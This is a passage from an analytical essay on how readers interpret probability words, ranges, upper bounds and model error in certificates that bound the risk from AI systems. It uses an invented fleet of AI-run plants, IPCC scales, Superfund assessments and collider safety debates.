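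A harm certificate needs the same distinction, because a bound of 1 in a million from well-tested models deserves more trust than the same bound from untested ones. But if the developer wrote "high confidence" beside the bound, some readers would probably take this as another probability, perhaps a 90 per cent chance that the bound was correct. Grades of confidence also depend on who assigns them. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, argues that IPCC confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that others can't replicate, and proposes that studies of climate policy base them on systematic reviews of the evidence instead. A developer has even more reason to use a method that others can check, since it has a financial interest in the grade.

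It isn't clear whether the IPCC's seventh assessment will use the 2010 scales or a revised version. Governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish its three main reports at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). The first sign of which scales it will use may come from a special report on cities, which the panel is due to discuss in Singapore in March 2027, according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

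### Words, numbers or both

People usually prefer to express probabilities in words, which feel more natural. A precise number can make a probability seem better known than it is. Words also help experts who disagree to publish together. If one thinks the chance of an event is 70 per cent and another thinks 85 per cent, both can sign a sentence that calls it "likely".

Budescu and colleagues think the drawbacks of this flexibility outweigh its benefits. A quarter of their participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent, even in a sentence about past temperatures whose writers almost certainly meant a higher figure. Readers probably disagreed more about the phrase than the experts did about the climate. A range of numbers would have shown the experts' disagreement without adding the readers'.

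People tend to prefer numbers when they receive information, even though they prefer words when they give it. In one study that Jenkins and colleagues describe, people trusted a hypothetical doctor more if the doctor put a risk in numbers, although the advantage was smaller among those less comfortable with arithmetic. In another, people were more willing to take a medicine when its possible side effects, all with a probability of 14 per cent or less, were described with numbers. In a third, about a volcanic eruption with a much higher probability, more people recommended evacuation when they saw numerical ranges than words.

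In the last two results, numbers calmed people in one case and alarmed them in the other. Both results would make sense if readers take words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the real ones. Words would then make small risks seem larger and large risks seem smaller, while numbers would leave people closer to the real probability. The researchers gave other explanations, such as the ambiguity of words, and did not design their studies to test this one. If it is right, it matters for a harm certificate, where the true probability is about as far from 50 per cent as it could be.

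Negotiators can also argue over which terms in a fixed vocabulary to use. Government delegates approve the summaries of IPCC reports sentence by sentence. When they met in 2021, according to *Uncertainty*, the Saudi delegation objected to the word "dominant" because it was not on the IPCC's scales, and challenged other statements that lacked a formal likelihood or confidence term. Germany's delegates instead asked why some findings carried a term when the report could have stated them as facts. Numbers wouldn't end such arguments in a licensing dispute, but an argument about a calculation at least leaves a record that others can check.

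### Could a scale go lower than 1 per cent?

The obvious fix is to add terms for smaller probabilities. Budescu's proposals for the IPCC kept its seven terms, and the European Food Safety Authority's lowest band, like the IPCC's, runs from 0 to 1 per cent. Some medical scales go lower. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed calling a health risk "very low" if its probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, "minimal" if it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and "negligible" if it was smaller. European rules for medicine leaflets define a "very rare" side effect as one that occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients.

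Researchers have tested medical risk scales on patients, who perceived the risk of side effects as higher when they read words than when they read numbers. There seem to be no tests of whether readers can tell a "minimal" chance of a fatal industrial accident from a "negligible" one. "Negligible" describes the size of a risk but also implies that it doesn't matter, which residents may dispute. AI developers invite the same dispute when they call a risk "very low" or "low", especially if they don't give a number.

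The last term on any verbal scale has to cover everything down to zero. "Very rare" covers both 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a billion, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. A separate word for each factor of ten between 1 per cent and 1 in a billion would add seven terms to a scale. Most of the Illinois readers who saw only words could not keep four terms in order, so they would have little chance of ordering eleven unless each came with its number.

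## How do readers understand ranges and upper bounds?

A developer that reports the risk from the invented plants in numbers could publish the whole range that the three world models cover, "between 2 in a billion and 1 in a million" per plant per year, or only the upper bound, "at most 1 in a million". Both statements are accurate, but neither gives a best estimate, and experiments suggest that many readers will come up with their own.

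### A known chance feels safer

People generally prefer a known chance to an unknown one, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described it in 1961 using an urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. If a bet on red and a bet on blue offer the same prize, most people bet on red. Ellsberg then added yellow to both bets, so that one pays out on red or yellow and the other on blue or yellow. Most people now choose blue or yellow, because they know that sixty of the ninety marbles are one of those colours.

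In both rounds people pick the bet whose chance they know, but no single probability for blue can justify both choices. Choosing red over blue in the first round makes sense only if blue has a probability below 1/3. The second round adds yellow to both bets, which raises their chances of winning equally, so choosing blue or yellow makes sense only if blue has a probability above 1/3.

A resident could face a similar choice between two plants. One has a known accident chance of 700 in a billion per year, and the other has the certificate's range, 2 to 1,000 in a billion. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer the first plant, even though the second plant's average chance is only 15 in a billion when the three models are weighted using the records. That preference is defensible, because the first plant is safer if the pessimistic model is right. Similarly, in insurance experiments by Schade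 and colleagues, people offered more for cover when they were given an ambiguous probability of loss.

### What readers imagine inside a range

A range doesn't show how likely each value within it is. Readers might assume that all the values are equally likely (a flat distribution), that the middle values are most likely (a bell shape), or that the true value is near one end.

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (*At Home on the Range?*, 2015) ran three studies and found that people varied substantially in the distributions they perceived within a range. The pattern was similar whether the range described an outcome, such as a rise in sea level, or a probability. A harm certificate gives a range of probabilities, so research on how people read forecasts of rainfall or costs is probably relevant to it too.

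People often seem to think that all outcomes within a range are equally likely, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on words and ranges that cites the same studies. Skill with numbers may not prevent this assumption. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, an experiment on how people use intervals, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more likely to assume a roughly flat distribution.

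For most published ranges, treating every value as equally likely is a modest mistake. Statisticians usually report a confidence interval around a central estimate, and values near the centre are more plausible than those at the edges. A credal set gives no value in its range more weight than another. A flat distribution makes a definite claim about likelihood, though readers might think it equally neutral. If every value between 2 and 1,000 in a billion is equally likely, there is a 96 per cent chance that the true figure is above the middle model's estimate of 40 in a billion. An engineer who thinks in factors of ten might instead spread the probability evenly over those factors and put that chance at 52 per cent, but the credal set supports neither number.

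Readers can also choose the end of the range that suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) showed in two studies that people's motivations affect which values they consider more likely within an ambiguous range. With a forecast of rising seas, someone who doubts climate change can favour the low end and someone who worries about it can favour the high end, without either misquoting the forecast. The top of the plants' range is 500 times the bottom, so a shareholder and a neighbour who both accept the certificate could hold very different views of the danger.

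A range also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Teigen describes how people think someone who gives a wide range for the price of a flight is well informed, because ticket prices vary, but think someone who gives a wide range for the distance to the destination is ignorant, because the distance is fixed. All the plants run the same software, and their range exists because nobody knows which model is right. But a resident could read it like a range of ticket prices, conclude that some plants have a chance of 2 in a billion and others 1 in a million, and wonder which kind is nearby.

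People confuse a range's width with how likely it is to be correct. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but Teigen reports that less numerate participants tended to associate narrow ranges with high probabilities. In research on projected warming, participants generally thought wide ranges conveyed more uncertainty, but a majority also judged them more certain to be correct.

These reactions give a developer a reason to use fewer models. Without the pessimistic model, the range shrinks to between 2 and 40 in a billion. Many readers would think the narrower range means the engineers know more, even though they have only stopped considering one possibility.

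### Does a range cost trust?

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent, and evidence from the 1990s gave some support to that expectation. When Johnson and Slovic showed people ranges for environmental health risks, some participants took the ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while others took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. When a range did make an agency seem honest, this didn't appear to offset doubts about its competence.

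Larger experiments since then have had more reassuring results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone who read about unemployment saw an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and another read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

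On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 for people who saw only the estimate, 4.3 for those who also saw the range and 3.5 for those who read the verbal warning. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. The range didn't reduce trust in the report's writers, but the verbal warning reduced it slightly.

Across all four online experiments, numerical ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. BBC readers who saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it as much.

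The third experiment, the most relevant to a certificate, compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. People who read that unemployment fell "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" trusted the figure about as much as those who saw no range. People who read only that it fell by between 17,000 and 215,000 trusted the figure about half a point less on the seven-point scale. A range from a credal set also has no central estimate, so it resembles the version people trusted less.

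If the data support weighting the models, a developer could add their weighted average, 15 in a billion, to the range as a central estimate. Without such data, a developer who added a best estimate would win trust by claiming knowledge that the engineers lack.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues tested whether readers notice how wide a range is. They halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, and neither change affected how uncertain people thought the number was. They suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was large or small. The plants' range might therefore cause no more concern than one that covered a factor of two.

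Political views had less effect on trust than one might expect from research on motivated readers. The fourth experiment used figures on migration from the European Union to the UK. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number and its source less in every format, but they reacted to the range in much the same way as people with positive attitudes. This is compatible with the earlier research, because motivation may affect which part of a range people believe without affecting whether they resent being given one.

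It is uncertain how far these results apply to a harm certificate. The unemployment range in the first experiment extended only about 5 per cent either side of the estimate. In the widest range above, the upper end was about 13 times the lower, but for the plants it was 500 times the lower. The numbers also came from official reports, whereas a developer needs a licence for its own software, so readers may be more likely to suspect that a wide range serves its interests.

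### What "less than" suggests

An upper bound alone gives readers even less information than a range. "At most 1 in a million" is true if the chance is 1 in a million, 2 in a billion or zero.

In conversation, people narrow down a range by assuming that the speaker is being helpful. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the occasion requires. Teigen applies this to a scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". Listeners expect something close to 1.5, because a scientist who had 4 degrees in mind would have named a higher limit. Similarly, a reader of the certificate would expect the chance to be only a little below 1 in a million, because a developer who knew it was 2 in a billion would surely have advertised that.

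The reasoning is sound for everyday speech but not for a certificate, where the number comes from the most pessimistic model on a list or from the limit the regulator set. A developer whose calculation gave 0.3 in a million might still publish "at most 1 in a million" because the licence requires that statement.

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, studied what people infer from a single limit besides the probability itself. In three experiments, people read climate forecasts with a probability of "over X%" or "under Y%". The "over" forecasts drew attention to the event happening, and the "under" forecasts to it not happening. When asked why a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size, people mostly explained why it would melt. When the forecast was "under 50%", they mostly explained why melting would slow down.

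Pearson (2018), in *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, gives figures from these experiments. On average, people took "over 50%" to mean about 52 per cent and "under 70%" to mean about 57 per cent. Yet the wording led them to think that the forecaster who said "over 50%" expected the event and that the one who said "under 70%" did not.

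If this carries over to the invented plants, a resident could put the chance of an accident close to 1 in a million, some 65 times the weighted average, and still get the impression that no accident will happen. But Hohle and Teigen's forecasts had probabilities between 30 and 70 per cent, and the effect might be weaker for a tiny probability because "less than" already sounds natural with small numbers. Teigen's counts from Google News show that writers use "less than X per cent" mainly for low percentages and "more than" for the whole scale.

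People can also read a trend into a limit. When they hear that tomorrow's temperature will be "below" some figure, they expect it to be colder than today. A new certificate of "less than 1 in a million" could likewise make people think the risk is falling, even if nobody had calculated it before.

The phrases "at most" and "a maximum of" include the limit itself, while "less than" and "under" exclude it. Teigen and colleagues found that the inclusive phrases suggest a smaller range around the true value when people are uncertain about a fixed fact, such as the distance between two cities. A developer may therefore prefer "at most", but it would strengthen the impression that the true chance is close to the limit.

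Readers may not even remember the words "more than" or "less than". Pearson asked 101 people to read forecasts such as "more than 60%" or "less than 60%" likely, answer other questions for about four minutes and then fill in the missing probability. Between 40 and 63 per cent recalled the number correctly, depending on the forecast. Only 4 people wrote that the probability had been "more than" or "less than" the number in one scenario, and 7 did in the other. Pearson had expected the opposite, because research on memory for risk suggests that people remember the general meaning longer than the exact figures.

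Some participants may have remembered the words and seen no need to write them down, so a second study with 92 people added a multiple-choice test. Each option combined a number with "more than", "less than" or "about". Only 40 people chose the right words for the first forecast and 33 for the second, while guessing would have produced about 31. For the first forecast, "about" was the most popular choice. The samples were small, and the forecasts concerned climate change. A regulator who has the certificate doesn't need to remember the wording, but a resident who heard the number on the radio might easily repeat "at most 1 in a million" as "about 1 in a million".

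Pearson's participants also rated forecasts with "less than" lower on a combined scale that she calls credibility. In the first study, the scale mixed how certain and pessimistic the scientist seemed with how severe the situation seemed, so a low score partly means that people found the news less bad, which is what a developer with a harm certificate would want.

Teigen cites research by Howe and colleagues in which people trusted climate predictions less when they gave only the worst case than when they gave a complete range. A harm certificate with only an upper bound also gives only the worst case, so a range may be the better choice for a developer who wants people to believe the certificate. However, participants also saw a most likely value, which the credal set cannot provide.

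### Upper bounds at waste sites

American regulators have used upper bounds on small probabilities for decades. To estimate the chance that a person exposed to a chemical will develop cancer, assessors at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) multiply several quantities, such as the chemical's concentration in drinking water, how much water people drink, how many years they are exposed and how strongly the chemical promotes cancer. The evidence for each is thin, so assessors have often chosen cautious values. The EPA has described the results as plausible upper bounds and acknowledged that the true risk may be as low as zero.

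When assessors multiply cautious values, the caution compounds. If three quantities are each set at three times their average, the product is 27 times the product of the averages.

Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, recalculated the risks at 141 sites under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, using average values in place of cautious ones. The EPA's estimates were 27 times as high as the recalculated ones.

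The difference affected clean-up decisions. The EPA generally required a clean-up if a site's lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000, and let its officials decide if the risk was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A site with an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 would need a clean-up, but dividing that estimate by 27 gives 1 in 27,000, which would leave the decision to officials. Viscusi and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of the sites requiring a clean-up would have moved into this discretionary range.

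Officials can reasonably base a cautious policy on an upper bound without believing that the bound is the true risk. But ranking sites by their bounds can mislead them. Suppose site A has a bound of 6 in 10,000 and an average estimate of 1 in 100,000, while site B has a bound of 3 in 10,000 and an average estimate of 1 in 10,000. An official with money for one site would choose A based on the bounds, although B is expected to cause ten times as many cancers among the same number of people. A's bound is higher because engineers know less about that site.

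In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied clean-up decisions at 130 sites. Regulators' target risk levels depended largely on political factors and on biases in how they perceived risk. The regulators also did not distinguish between risks to people who lived near a site and risks to hypothetical future residents. So officials may overlook the conditions behind a small risk estimate even when their job requires them to know those conditions.

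*The Superfund Debate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Hamilton and Viscusi's case against the programme, points out that counting expected cancers gives little weight to the danger to a small group living next to a site. It adds that many of the problems Hamilton and Viscusi described had since been addressed, though not always in ways they would like. The figure of 27 therefore describes Superfund in the 1990s and may not apply now.

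### Belief and Plausibility

A regulator could avoid the confusion between bounds and estimates by giving each end of a range its own name. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes this for catastrophic AI risks in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He objects that a single probability mixes randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is mostly ignorance.

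His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about rolling a star have three different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 | One side is known to have a star |
| How plausible is it that a star could come up? | 4/6 | Four sides might have one |
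| What is the probability of a star? | 1/3 | One of the three sides seen has a star |

Lohn calls the first answer Belief and the second Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief counts only the evidence for an outcome, while Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. Revealing the three hidden sides would close the gap, and both would then equal the probability. The answer of 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side was as likely to have a star as not would answer 5/12.

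Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die these would be 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the probability, so very different opinions can produce the same figure. An expert with strong evidence on both sides might give 0.25, 0.75 and 0, while one who knows almost nothing might give 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent in both cases, but plausibility is 25 per cent for the first expert and 99.7 per cent for the second.

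For the die, Belief and Plausibility are exactly the lower and upper probability. Lohn warns that they may no longer be bounds on a probability after we combine conflicting evidence. Suppose one expert gives a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and another gives 20 per cent, both claiming no ignorance. Multiplying their probabilities gives a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict.

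Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both come to 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 per cent. That is lower than either expert's own figure, so a reader would be wrong to take the Plausibility of 4.2 per cent as an upper limit on what the experts thought.

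The problem is more serious with tiny probabilities. If two engineers each put the chance of an accident at 1 in a million and claim no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives 1 in a trillion, because it treats their estimates as independent evidence. Engineers who worked from the same plant records are not independent. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would leave the answer at 1 in a million. A regulator would therefore have to check how a developer had combined its experts' opinions before relying on a Plausibility figure.

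For the invented plants, the Belief would be 2 in a billion and the Plausibility 1 in a million, provided the regulator accepted the three models as the only possibilities. These are the lower and upper probabilities under other names. The new names might stop readers from taking either end of the range as the best estimate, and Lohn argues that people already know the words. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who has often criticised the method, agrees that its language is close to how people summarise what they have observed.

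People know words like "plausible" in their everyday senses. Someone who calls an accident "plausible" usually means that it could well happen, so the technical statement "the Plausibility of an accident is 1 in a million" may sound like a contradiction. The IPCC also gave technical meanings to familiar words, and its readers largely kept using their own meanings. Lohn says the reason to move beyond probability is more to communicate risk better than to improve accuracy, but he reports no experiment with readers to test that claim.

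### The two statements for the invented plants

Reading "at most 1 in a million" as "about 1 in a million" would make the plants look worse than the evidence suggests. For a regulator this is usually the safer mistake, but it can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose plants with human operators have a well-measured accident rate of 0.5 in a million per year. A reader who compares that rate with the certificate would conclude that the AI system doubles the danger. But the certificate gives only an upper bound, so the system may be much safer than human operators, or twice as dangerous if the pessimistic model is right.

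Publishing the range shows that the chance could be far lower, but the figure readers take from it depends on how likely they think each value in the range is. The table gives the number of accidents expected across all 5,000 plants in ten years under each interpretation.

| Reading of "between 2 in a billion and 1 in a million" | Chance per plant per year | Expected accidents in ten years |
|---|---|---|
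| The low end is right | 2 in a billion | 0.0001 |
| The middle, counted in factors of ten | 45 in a billion | 0.002 |
| Flat, or bell-shaped around the middle | 501 in a billion | 0.025 |
| The high end is right | 1,000 in a billion | 0.05 |

A reader who imagines a flat or bell-shaped distribution between 2 and 1,000 in a billion ends up at about 501, or half the upper bound. The lower bound barely affects this estimate, since raising it 100 times, to 200 in a billion, would move the middle only to 600. The lower bound would matter far more to a reader who wants to believe it. Publishing the range could therefore change few neutral opinions while giving a developer's supporters a figure to quote that is 500 times smaller than the upper bound.

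The range "2 in a billion to 1 in a million" is also hard to read because its ends have different denominators. A reader who looks mainly at the counts sees it fall from 2 to 1. Readers have to convert 2 in a billion to 0.002 in a million to see how far apart the ends are.

Teigen reports that experts sound as if they disagree when one gives a lower limit and the other an upper limit, even if their estimates are compatible. A developer who said "less than 1 in a million" and an inspector who said "more than 2 in a billion" would probably seem to disagree, although both took their numbers from the same three models.

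## What does the number leave out if the model may be wrong?

The certificate for the invented plants holds "given these three world models". The real chance of an accident may be far above 1 in a million if none of the three is close enough to the truth, perhaps because a reaction that no chemist foresaw can start in a storage tank. Model error is the possibility that every world model used is wrong in a way that matters. Publishing the whole range does not account for this error, because both ends of the range come from the same three models.

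### Two ways for an accident to happen

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked what someone should believe after reading an expert report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The experts can only calculate that chance by assuming their argument is sound. Any argument may contain a hidden flaw, and the chance that theirs does is probably much greater than one in a billion.

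Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up. The probability of each is the chance that the argument is in that state, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", and the experts' report includes only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

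For the plants, A means that at least one of the three world models is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of them is adequate, and that in that case a plant's yearly chance of an accident would be 1 in 100.

| Case | Chance of the case | Yearly chance of an accident in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model is adequate | 999 in 1,000 | At most 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
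| No model is adequate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the certified figure, and most of it comes from the case the engineers did not model. If they refined their models until the certified figure fell to 1 in a billion, the total would still be just over 10 in a million.

The expected number of accidents across the fleet doesn't show how uneven the risk is. Multiplying 11 in a million by 50,000 plant-years gives 0.55 expected accidents in ten years. But all 5,000 plants rely on the same three models, so the models fail for all of them or for none. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the expected number is at most 0.05, as certified, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that accidents happen about once a week.

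According to Ord and colleagues, doubt about an argument is likely to raise the estimate when the calculated probability is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that in general it might just as well lower the estimate. For ordinary risks the correction is negligible, as in their example of a 10 per cent risk that becomes 10.001 per cent.

### Where the extra numbers come from

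The formula needs two numbers that no certificate contains: the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of harm if it is.

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate the chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical research estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals' papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, but physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

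A finer method is to estimate separately the chances that the theory is inadequate, that the model built from it is inadequate, and that the calculation contains a mistake. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them, so the researchers think it is reasonable to assume that risk analysts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip in each simple calculation. Their example of a bad model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For a bad theory, they cite Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he made before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

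A harm certificate could guard against calculation errors better than most risk reports do. If a computer can check the verifier's proof, a mistake in the calculation is much less likely to go unnoticed. But the proof covers only what the engineers put into the model, so it offers no protection if they left out a reaction in the storage tank.

The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to use. For the plants, an estimate of 1 in 10 would give a total of 101 in a million, while 1 in 10,000 would give 1.1 in a million. A critic can fairly call these inputs guesses. Accident-free operation can rule out some of the worst guesses, but not a flaw that appears only in rare conditions. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100, the chance of a thousand plant-years without an accident would be only 1 in 23,000.

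*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public decisions, responds to the complaint that AI risks lack objective probabilities. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements when doing nothing is itself a choice. The same argument applies to the plants. A regulator who uses only the certified number is also making a guess, either that the models cannot be wrong or that nothing bad would happen if they were.

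Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They then apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the regulator should take the certificate at face value. The plants' risk would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 in a million, which is still twice the certified figure.

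### Can the guarantee include model error?

Dalrymple and colleagues have an answer to the worry that the world is too complex to model. A world model "can (and should)" include uncertainty about itself, they write, and the verifier can take that uncertainty into account. Their example is a safety specification that covers n steps. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets the specification inside the model, then the system will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

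(1 − ε)^n

For plant software that takes one action a minute, an ε of 1 in a million per action guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a year without a breach. Keeping the chance of a breach below 1 in a million per year would take a limit of about 1 in 530 billion per action. Nobody can measure an error rate that low, so the limit would have to rest on another argument, which could itself be flawed.

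The formula removes one of the two guesses. It treats every error in the model as a breach of the specification, so nobody has to estimate how dangerous an error would be. The resulting number is much higher, as the plants show. All four figures below use the same certificate and, where needed, the same guesses of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

| Treatment of model error | Yearly figure for one plant |
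|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1 in a million |
| Weigh it by its probability, as Ord and colleagues do | 11 in a million |
| Count every model failure as an accident, as Dalrymple and colleagues do | 1,001 in a million |
| Add "none of the three is adequate" to the credal set as a fourth model | 10,000 in a million |

In the last row, the upper probability is the guess of 1 in 100, whatever the other three models predict. The cautious theory of Bengio and colleagues would give the same result, because the fourth model's weight times its probability of harm is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the largest product among the original three. Including model error in a worst-case bound can therefore replace the engineers' calculation with a guess.

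Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be acting in a world that can be modelled. This is a reason to think good world models can exist, but it does not show that a particular developer has one. They add that every strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for preferring a certificate to informal testing, but a certificate also gives readers a figure of 1 in a million that they could misread, which informal testing doesn't do.

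Ord and colleagues explain why no certificate can fully close the gap. An argument can include checks for mistakes in its parts, such as a second proof of the same point, but accounting for a mistake in the whole argument takes another argument at a higher level. Readers can learn from a confidence grade like the IPCC's that a gap exists, but not how much to add for it.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

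In the late 1990s, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State would create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert all the matter they touched into strange matter and eventually consume the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also calculated upper bounds on the risk from the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon survives and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

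Arnon Dar and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. Wit Busza's group obtained bounds between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 10,000, depending on its assumptions, and wrote that even the weakest bound left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these probabilities by the six billion people then alive. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone gives an expected 120 deaths. He thought the government would never have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that, by accepted principles of risk analysis, a small chance of a very large loss is at least as bad as losing the expected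 amount for certain.

Kent added that the bounds were not estimates of the true risk, which might be zero and is zero if current theory is right. But someone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would still go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. After Kent's criticism, Busza's group withdrew the phrase about a comfortable margin and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also tightened its bounds by a factor of ten. The weakest was then 1 in 100,000, which would mean 60,000 expected deaths if the risk were that high. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the earlier version.

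Dar's group was also wrong to write that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Its bound of 1 in 50 million per decade adds up to 1 over those 50 million decades, so it would allow a very high chance that the Earth is destroyed in that time.

None of these criticisms challenged the physics, but the calculations could be wrong too. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a 1 in a million probability of error "far from negligible" when the catastrophe is global. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is 150,000 times the ten-year bound.

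In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Kent also made a mistake in his published paper, doubling the weakest of the Busza group's bounds, and corrected it only in 2015, after a reader queried the figure.

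CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10^-40, which is 1 divided by a 1 with forty zeros. If there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument behind this number is flawed, the number can be right only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is below 10^-36. Ord and colleagues set a much looser standard, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, and thought the safety report still fell short. To meet that limit with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no reason to assume it was.

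They nevertheless praised the structure of the argument Mangano and Steven Giddings published in 2008, in which each layer counts only if the ones before it fail. It first gives several reasons why black holes should decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If they neither decayed nor stayed charged, old white dwarf stars show that they would grow too slowly to matter.

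A developer could protect a harm certificate in the same way. Suppose a second, independent argument also shows that the plants' accident risk is at most 1 in a million, and it too has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed would be 1 in a million, which would lower the total from 11 in a million to about 1.01 in a million. That calculation fails if one mistake can undermine both arguments, just as shared causes undermined the Reactor Safety Study's estimates for backup systems.

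### The Space Shuttle

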